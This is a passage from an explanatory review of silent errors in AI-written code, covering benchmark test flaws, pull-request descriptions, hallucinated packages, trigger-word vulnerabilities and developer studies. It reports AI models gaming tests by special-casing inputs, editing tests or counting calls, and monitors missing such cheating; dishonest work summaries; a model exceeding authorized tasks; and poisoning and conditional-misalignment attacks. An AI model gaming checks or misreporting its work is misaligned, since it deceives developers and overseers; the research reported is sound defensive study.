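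Their main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, because the other program accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would cause an error on a site whose settings store the password as a number. But the request didn't mention numeric passwords, so the 25 patches are arguably just less careful than the developers' fix rather than wrong.

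Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests. Without these tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2%.

They also read 100 of the rejected patches to see what kinds of mistakes had got through. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. Only 14 contained simpler mistakes, such as a mismatched type or a count that was off by one.

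The largest classification of errors in generated code covers much more visible mistakes. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) sorted 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or crashed, and found many undeclared variables and missing imports. These failures come with a message about their cause, while explaining a wrong answer requires knowing what the program was meant to do. The study excluded programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, so its percentages don't show how common silent errors are.

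Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, apply a stricter standard than the tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected 32% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged.

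Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the "half" is not an error rate. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

SWE-bench Verified counts some correct patches as wrong. OpenAI reviewed 138 of its tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious defects in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests failed unless the patch contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for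 features that weren't in the task description. OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, so the share of defective tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were one of the main causes, but the audit also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had this second problem, while a review by AI agents put the share at 4.1%.

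Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models compare each task's description with its tests. Both models judged the tests too strict for 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. After a model loosened the strict tests in Verified, 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed them passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model was forced to loosen tests that neither of the first two models had criticized.

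METR found far fewer rejections of this kind. Its maintainers reviewed some of the patches that had failed the tests and considered the tests unfair for only one of 27 issues. The sample was small, and some of the patches came from models released in 2024, which probably made more real mistakes.

Strict tests may account for some of the silent semantic failures that Mehta reports. On eight of the 50 tasks, every model failed every run, which Mehta attributes to bug reports whose obvious reading is misleading. But Aggarwal and Hu judged the tests too strict for 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved.

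One of Mehta's own examples, from the astronomy software package Astropy, is open to this objection. Astropy automatically converted certain data to another type when a user added them to a table. Claude and GPT-5 added a warning and kept the conversion, but the tests required its removal. The original report, reproduced in Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, proposes adding a warning first and removing the conversion in a later version, so the models had carried out the first step. A model that passed might also have remembered the answer, since OpenAI got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the deleted lines from memory.

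### The share of wrong patches among those that pass

Let *q* be the share of an agent's patches that are wrong, and *d* the share of wrong patches that the tests catch. If the tests accept every correct patch, then the share of wrong patches among those that pass is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*).

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches and 30% of them are wrong. Tests that catch 80% of the wrong patches let 60 through, along with the 700 correct ones, so 7.9% of the passing patches are wrong. If the tests catch only 50%, they let 150 through and the share rises to 17.6%.

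The figures for SWE-bench Verified allow a rough estimate of *d*. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, and of these 15,000 attempts, 11,041 passed and 3,959 failed. If all the failed attempts were wrong, and if Yu, Cao and colleagues found every wrong patch among the rest, then *q* was 41% and the original tests caught 64% of the wrong patches (*d*). But some of the failed patches were probably correct. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests is counted as correct, *d* falls to about 55%. This figure is approximate because the two studies may not have used the same 30 agents. Still, the drop shows that overly strict tests can make a test suite seem better at catching errors than it is.

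Better models produce a smaller share of wrong patches (*q*), but checks may also catch a smaller share of those wrong patches (*d*). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. In an invented example, a new model lowers *q* from 50% to 10%, but its mistakes are subtler, so *d* falls from 90% to 50%. The model makes one-fifth as many mistakes, but the share of passing patches that are wrong falls only from 9.1% to 5.3%.

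### Revising until the tests pass

When an agent has revised its code until every test passes, a reviewer who reruns the same tests will catch none of the remaining errors, so *d* is zero for that second check.

Repeated attempts can also increase the share of passing patches that are wrong, even when the tests remain equally good at catching errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that generating new solutions until one passes can't reduce the chance that a passing solution on a given task is wrong. Across a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the share of passing solutions that are wrong rises. Suppose a model gets 10% of its attempts wrong on half the tasks and 90% wrong on the other half, and the tests always catch 80% of the wrong attempts. After one attempt per task, 17% of the passing patches are wrong. If the model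 keeps trying until every task has a passing patch, 33% are wrong. The share rises because every hard task now ends with a passing patch, whereas most would have visibly failed after one attempt.

An agent that reads the error messages may lower *d* as well. It can fix the one case that a failing test checks and leave the underlying fault in place. This can happen without any intention to cheat, although some agents do write code to satisfy a test instead of the task.

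*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied revisions meant to make a patch pass a generated test, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 449 tasks. For each task, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the bug report. The patch passed the generated test on 229 tasks, but on 50 of those (21.8%) it failed the benchmark's own tests. For the other 220 tasks, the model revised the patch or the generated test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more patches that passed the generated test, of which 14 (64%) failed the benchmark's tests.

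In one example, Django's administration pages displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard data format. The model's first patch failed the generated test. The revised patch passed, but it showed the placeholder for an empty field when the data couldn't be converted to JSON. The page would then look as if nothing had been stored, a silent error like the shop's empty list.

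These results don't establish that the revisions caused the high error rate, because the 22 patches came from tasks on which the first attempt had failed, and those tasks were probably harder. Ahmed and colleagues also ran versions in which the model couldn't see the generated test and learned only whether the test passed. In these, 13 of 18 and 8 of 14 newly passing patches were wrong, so hiding the test made no clear difference. When they let the model work with the benchmark's own tests for the fix, 223 patches passed them, and 13 of those (5.8%) broke something else in the program.

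## Code that does more, less or other than its description says

Undocumented behavior is hard to count because researchers have no list of it to check the code against. Most published counts cover things easier to measure, such as whether a description mentions the right kinds of file or whether a package exists. Much of the remaining evidence is single examples.

### Descriptions that don't match the change

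A reviewer usually reads an agent's description before its code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to open-source projects, and found a strong mismatch in 406 of them, or 1.7%.

The count comes from a simple formula, which gives each pull request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

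0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the pull request changed the kinds of file its description mentions, such as tests. The task-type part checks whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". Gong and colleagues counted any score below 0.61 as a strong mismatch.

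The formula does not measure what the code does. The shop's account lookup would probably score well because its description is short, the change is small and the wording suits a new feature. The default key "changeme" would not affect the score.

To check the formula, two of the researchers read 600 of the pull requests. The formula flagged 31 descriptions, of which 23 were misleading, a precision of 74.2%. It missed another 19, so it found 23 of the 42 misleading descriptions, a recall of 54.8%.

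If precision and recall were the same across the whole dataset as among the 600, about 550 descriptions would be misleading, or 2.4%. But recall in the dataset is probably lower, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the full range of scores, and low scores were about three times as common among them as in the dataset. The formula passed 569 of the 600, and 19 of those (3.3%) were misleading. If 3.3% of the 22,841 descriptions it passed in the dataset were also misleading, the dataset's total would be about 1,060, or 4.6%. That figure is uncertain because it depends on 19 cases. All these estimates leave out descriptions that the researchers judged only partly wrong.

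The share of pull requests with flagged descriptions ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Many of Copilot's were probably unfinished drafts, because developers merged only 8 of its 234 flagged pull requests, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Across all five agents, developers merged 115 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and these 115 were only about 0.6% of all the pull requests they merged.

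The researchers also classified 432 partial or strong mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes that the agent hadn't made. It left out something significant in another 22.0% and contained generic or placeholder text in 18.8%.

Changes that a description omits matter more as hidden hazards than features it falsely claims. People usually notice when a feature they asked for is missing, but they don't know to look for an undescribed change, such as a default key or a needless edit to code that was already correct. The main exception is a claimed security check that doesn't exist, because its absence causes no trouble until someone attacks the program.

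The 22.0% is a share of the mismatches that the researchers read, and their sample probably contains too few understated changes. Many of the cases came from pull requests that the formula had flagged, and the formula gives most weight to claims about files that never changed.

### Changes that leave the documentation alone

Over time, people rely more on a program's documentation than on its old pull request descriptions. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests from the same five agents and found that 63.2% changed code without updating any documentation file. Both studies used a public collection that ends in August 2025, so neither covers the newest agents.

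Much of this is probably ordinary practice. If a bug fix makes a program work as its manual already describes, the manual needs no update. The rates fit this explanation. Among merged refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does, 77.5% left the documentation unchanged, compared with 55.2% of new features. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no comparable data on human pull requests, so they don't claim that the pattern is unique to agents.

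Their measure is also crude. It excludes code comments and documentation on separate websites, but an unrelated edit to a list of recent changes counts as a documentation update. If the shop's agent had added a line about account lookup to the user guide, its pull request would count as documented even if the default key was still not mentioned.

Undocumented changes may cause more trouble later, but the evidence is weak. Within 90 days, a bug fix touched 16.6% of the code files that agents had changed without updating documentation, compared with 14.9% of the others. The comparison doesn't account for the type of task, which could matter because bug fixes seldom come with new documentation and a file that has needed one fix may well need another. A missing documentation update is more likely to be a real gap when the change adds a feature, but the 63.2% figure doesn't measure how often behavior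 goes undocumented.

### Code written to satisfy the test

An agent that can't solve a task may still find a way to pass its tests. It can write a program that checks for the exact input a test uses and returns the expected answer, but handles every other input wrongly. The program can also catch an error and carry on, which hides the failure. An agent with access to the tests can also edit them. In each case all the tests pass, but the program does something nobody asked for.

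*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this tendency by altering the tests for SWE-bench tasks and a set of shorter programming problems so that they contradicted the written request. In one version, a test expected a wrong answer, such as 3 instead of 2. In the other, two tests required different results from the same input. The main instructions told the models to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so any model that passed had broken its instructions.

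GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong answer.

GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of short problems with contradictory tests under looser instructions, but on only 1% under the strict ones. The loosest version told the model to pass all the tests, so a model that cheated was arguably following one of two conflicting instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strict instructions helped less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Adding an option to stop and ask for human help then lowered GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

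Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which a reviewer can see in the list of changed files. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as writing a function that counts how often a test has called it and varies its answer accordingly. Restoring the original tests undoes the edits but doesn't stop these tricks. Zhong and colleagues had other language models look for cheating in records of the agents' work. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

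These percentages show what a model may do when it is stuck or when a test is wrong. Such situations do arise, and SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains faulty tests. But the percentages are not rates for everyday programming, where a legitimate solution usually exists.

Newer Anthropic models cheat less on a similar test that the company runs. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. These rates aren't very comparable with the 2025 figures from ImpossibleBench, which uses different problems and instructions.

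A model can also misreport its work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which lists a rate of dishonest code summaries of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 65.2% rate suggests that the test uses situations where an honest summary would be awkward, so neither figure is comparable with the 1.7% that Gong and colleagues found in ordinary pull requests.

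*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, partly because it had gone beyond its authorized tasks and had not always disclosed what it had done. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models it released in November were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra is reliable across settings.

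### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that developers download from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Developers install a package with a single command that includes its name. Language models sometimes invent a plausible package name that no one has registered.

When a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, the mistake is visible at first because the installation fails with an error. It becomes hidden if an attacker learns which names models tend to invent and registers a malicious package under one of them. The next developer or agent to follow the model's suggestion sees a normal installation, and the attacker's code runs on their machine. If the package also does the job its name suggests, the program may pass its tests. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package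 Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Their rates of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was no better than the best model of 2024, to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was at 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this small group.

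The share of responses that named at least one nonexistent package was lower, between 2.2% and 3.4%. Churilov tested the models without tools, and an agent that looks up a package before using it could avoid many of these errors.

Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because they counted correct code as wrong. A Python package's name in code can differ from its name in the registry, as with the image package Pillow, which appears in code as PIL. Churilov removed many such cases and checked the remaining names against the live registries.

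The models invented 2,282 different names. All five models invented the same 104 of these, which made up 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of these shared names could therefore reach users of several companies' models. The registries partly limit this, since they block certain names, and some names belong to an organization that controls who can publish under them.

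About six months after the experiment, only 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered. If the models suggested every invented name equally often, about 3 answers in 10,000 would contain one that someone had since registered. Most of those packages may be harmless, because researchers also register names to keep attackers out. Churilov did not inspect most of the packages, but at least one carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

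Checking that a package exists is therefore a useful but incomplete defense. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a developer's own computer, using a detector that combined an existence check with a statistical classifier. Half of the package names it flagged existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`, so a developer who tried to install Pillow using the name in the code would get a different package. A low-quality package isn't necessarily malicious, but the program would still depend on code nobody meant to choose.

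### Irrelevant words in the prompt

A model might also write secure code in most situations and insecure code in a few. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote vulnerable code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*).

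The researchers prepared 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of a standing instruction to the model. The plainest version told the model only that it was an assistant that generates code. Others also named a customer, such as a bank, or a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. None of these additions was relevant to the tasks. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A language model graded the security of each response from 1 to 5.

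DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, 45% of the time, though a refusal is easier for users to notice than a vulnerability.

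CrowdStrike gives the example of a web application for a Uyghur group. The application had a working sign-up form and an administrators' page, but no login check, so anyone could open the page and see users' data. Repeated attempts to generate the application all produced severe flaws, while a similar site for football fans had milder ones. The example shows a hidden flaw clearly, but CrowdStrike chose the prompt because it contained several words that had already caused trouble.

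The figure for Tibet is uncertain. Each version of the instruction produced 250 responses. With the Tibet version, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 for the plain version. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons against the plain version, and about six would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone. It reports several significant results, especially for politically sensitive words, but mentions no correction for the number of comparisons. It also checked the grading model against a human on only 85 responses. The two agreed well overall, but the sample was too small to show whether the model graded more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet.

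An earlier account of the tests gives different figures. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, citing the Washington Post, reports that 22.8% of the code for industrial control systems was flawed, rising to 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State. If these figures come from the same kind of run, the industrial setting accounts for part of the rise from 19% to 27.2%, and Tibet adds only about 4 points. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies the finding as an AI incident, although the evidence comes from a laboratory test, not software in use.

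*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four approaches to reproducing CrowdStrike's result, none of which showed a noticeable effect from two of its triggers. One approach used 20 tasks with five responses each, but its grader rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. Another used 282 samples and static analysis. A test needs about 410 independent responses per condition to detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% four times out of five, so both tests were too small to rule out the effect. The team also lacked some details of CrowdStrike's method.

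Irrelevant context in general doesn't seem to affect code security. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) added harmless descriptions of industries such as healthcare and nuclear power to coding prompts. Scanners flagged 11.4% of the resulting code, compared with 14.0% for neutral prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study is weak evidence about CrowdStrike's claim because it tested no political words and DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of its prompts. But it does make it less likely that just any added detail would have had the effect CrowdStrike reported.

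If the effect is real, its cause is unknown. Deliberate sabotage is one possibility, but CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The Washington Post suggested that the training data might contain more good code from the United States than from places like Tibet. That could explain a difference between regions more easily than one between groups. The high figure for the Islamic State also suggests that the model may write worse code for any customer it has learned to treat as bad, whether or not the subject is sensitive in China.

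CrowdStrike suggests a similar explanation, that training on political rules taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that the association spread to its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that standard tests can miss it. After training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, models including DeepSeek-V3.1 gave normal answers to standard test questions, but gave harmful answers more often when the instructions mentioned coding. These experiments started with insecure code, though, and nobody has yet directly tested whether political training leads to insecure code, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires.

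## Experiments on how developers work with AI and how sure they are

Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot completed on risky tasks. People who use Copilot don't necessarily write less secure programs, though, because they can reject or repair bad suggestions and would have made some mistakes without it. To measure the net effect, researchers have given people the same programming tasks with and without an AI tool and compared the security of the results. These experiments include the human baseline that most laboratory tests lack, but with only 25 to 159 participants each, they can easily miss a modest difference.

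### Early experiments, mostly with students

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without AI. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. Both groups had two hours for a set of short tasks and could search the web. The researchers told them the tasks were security-related. Two researchers rated the security of each solution using task-specific criteria. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague, which left five.

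| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI | Insecure with AI | Insecure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

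The remaining solutions were partly secure or impossible to rate. On the folder task, for example, one participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added that it must not open anything outside the permitted folder. The assistant's new version checked only that the file's path began with the folder's name. The participant accepted this code, although an attacker can get around the check by starting the path in the permitted folder and then using ".." to leave it.

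The group without AI had only 14 people, so each one accounts for about 7 percentage points of its results. The clearest evidence of harm comes from the encryption task, where 17 of the 33 AI users wrote an insecure solution, compared with 2 of the 14 others. A gap that large would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time. On the signing task, only four people wrote a secure solution, one with AI and three without. Perry and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.039), but an exact test, which is more reliable for such small counts, gives about 0.07.

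The database task tests for SQL injection, the flaw in the shop's account lookup. The paper's text says 36% of solutions were injectable with AI and 7% without, a significant difference. But its results table lists 21% without AI, and in that case the difference is not significant.

When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The study is reasonable evidence that this assistant made people's code less secure on tasks like these, though the evidence is weaker than the study's summary suggests.

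Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found little difference between students with and without an AI assistant. They randomly divided 58 students into two equal groups and gave them two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory-handling mistakes are common and often dangerous. One group had an assistant that used a smaller Codex model to suggest the next lines of code. Three researchers read all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and recorded every weakness they found.

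The researchers tested whether they could rule out a rise of more than 10% in severe weaknesses per line, a limit they chose in advance. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The observed rate per line was lower with AI, by as much as 22% on one measure. Other papers often summarize the result as an increase in severe security bugs of up to 10%, although 10% was the limit being tested, not a measured increase.

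The comparison depends on how the weaknesses are counted. The assisted students wrote longer programs, which lowers their number of weaknesses per line. But their code averaged 2.21 severe weaknesses per compiling function, slightly more than the other group's 2.09. They also finished more of the assignment, with 204 compiling functions to the other group's 139, so their code contained more severe weaknesses in total, 451 compared with 290.

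Sandoval and colleagues also found that students in the assisted group had typed 63% of their programs' weaknesses themselves, while 36% came from suggestions they had accepted, sometimes after editing. Since the students had also typed about 60% of the code, the suggestions were roughly as flawed as their own work. However, some mistakes spread through the assistant. One was storing the location of an item's name instead of a copy of the name, which could cause the program to later read memory it had already released. This mistake was in the final programs of 24 assisted students, and for 17 of them it had first appeared in a suggestion.

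The third early experiment, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023), had 25 people solve two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without. Nearly all were students, and the researchers told them to write secure code. Two reviewers checked each solution for a list of possible weaknesses and scored it from 0 to 100, where 100 meant it had none of them.

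On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, the median was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without, a difference of one and a half of the 12 possible weaknesses. That difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.36), and only 18 solutions worked well enough to count. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, 8 scored higher with Copilot and 9 without it.

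Asare and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard problem may stop thinking about security and focus on getting the program to work, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. That is plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence that Copilot had any effect.

### Professional developers and newer models

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork and divided them into three groups of 53. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Each participant added registration, login and the handling of saved links to a small web application in Python. The researchers asked all participants to pay attention to security and gave each working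 program one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not significant (p = 0.077), but this doesn't show that Gemini had no effect. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which, given how much the scores varied, is a gap of roughly 0.6 points between the highest and lowest groups. The observed gap was 0.45 points, and the researchers could score only the 138 programs that worked, which reduced the chance of detecting a difference. A small benefit is therefore quite possible, and a large harm is unlikely because both Gemini groups scored higher than the group without AI.

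The average hides large differences between flaws:

| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Missing input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Almost nobody, with or without AI, protected against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Gemini users did better at storing passwords and avoiding SQL injection. Veracode's tests showed a similar contrast, with AI-written code avoiding SQL injection more often than cross-site scripting.

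Programming experience had a significant effect, though its correlation with score was weak (0.2). The odds of avoiding a flaw rose by 23% for roughly every five additional years of experience, although the paper also gives the increase as 43% in one place. Developers with security experience scored slightly lower than those without it (1.95 compared with 2.20), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

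A second study of freelancers used more specialized tasks. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers write two pieces of Java, one with Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a system that gives programs access to an account without its password. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one was done with Copilot, and told participants that the security of their code would be evaluated.

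Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced working code (91%), compared with 10 of the 22 without it (45%). No solution to either task was fully secure. On the connection task, for instance, no program checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different server could impersonate the intended server.

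No solution was fully secure, so the number of secure solutions can't show whether Copilot helped or harmed. Particular flaws were about as common with Copilot as without it. On the connection task, 19 of the 22 programs written without Copilot used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify one, compared with 18 of the 22 written with it. But Copilot doubled the number of OAuth programs that worked well enough to use, from 10 to 20, and all of those had security flaws. As with the students' shopping lists, people produced more code of about the same quality.

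### Noticing a bad suggestion

Ordinary experiments don't separate how often a tool makes bad suggestions from how often people accept them. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues focused on the second question by giving developers a deliberately unsafe tool. In a poisoning attack, someone plants insecure examples in the public code a model learns from, so that the model later suggests the same insecure code in certain situations.

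The researchers divided 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, into three groups. One group had a poisoned tool that wrote code on request, another had a poisoned tool that completed code as the developer typed, and a third had no tool. The tasks were to encrypt data, query a database and look up an internet address. Developers with the tool that wrote code on request produced vulnerable code in 70% to 100% of tasks, compared with 30% to 80% for those with the completion tool. The group with no tool also included insecure code less often than the group whose tool wrote code on request.

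These figures show that even professionals often fail to catch insecure code when an assistant offers it. They don't measure how secure ordinary assistants are, because the researchers had tampered with the tools and each group was very small. The results for the two tools may differ because a completion tool supplies only a small piece at a time, while a developer who receives a whole block can paste it in without thinking through each part.

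In a later study with fewer restrictions on how people worked, *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then observed 14 of them doing a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The task descriptions didn't mention security. Most of the paper reports that none of the 14 mentioned it in their first instructions, but one passage gives the number who didn't as 12. Only two found security problems that the task hadn't pointed out.

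One of those two engineers had asked for a function that lets users update their profiles. The agent's code took the user's account number from the incoming request without checking who had sent it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The engineer noticed at once. The agent had followed its instructions, which specified that the request should contain the account number but didn't mention checking the sender. The other engineer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it warned that an attacker could overload the service.

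The engineers had just discussed security in an interview, which should have made them more alert than usual, but they had little reason to be thorough in a research session. One said he was satisfied with the agent's output there but wouldn't be in his real job. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the agent made people less careful. Bappy and colleagues conclude from the interviews that AI shifts security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. If so, no person has checked earlier for whatever the reviewer overlooks.

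Asking about security can help, at least with simple flaws. Only two of the 44 developers in the Copilot study deliberately raised the subject. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code using security best practices. It corrected the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42%, but it left several OAuth flaws in place without mentioning them.

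### Belief in the code and trust in the tool

An overconfident developer thinks their code is more secure than it is. This is different from trusting an AI tool, since a developer may distrust the tool, check its code carefully, and then feel sure of the result. Greater confidence among AI users is misplaced only if their code hasn't improved to match.

After each task, Perry and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely", and asked AI users to also rate "I trusted the AI to produce secure code". On all five tasks, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure, even though it was less secure on four of them. The paper gives no significance test for the difference in confidence. In its example of people who wrote insecure encryption code, the average security rating was 3.5 with AI and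 2.0 without, but the second average comes from only two people.

AI users who wrote secure solutions trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure ones. On the folder task, trust ratings averaged 1.5 for the secure group and 4.0 for the insecure group. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.5. But the secure groups were small, with four AI users on the folder task and only one on the signing task. Participants also gave their ratings after they had finished. Someone who had rejected the assistant's code and written their own would naturally report low trust, so the pattern doesn't show that distrust made people's code safer.

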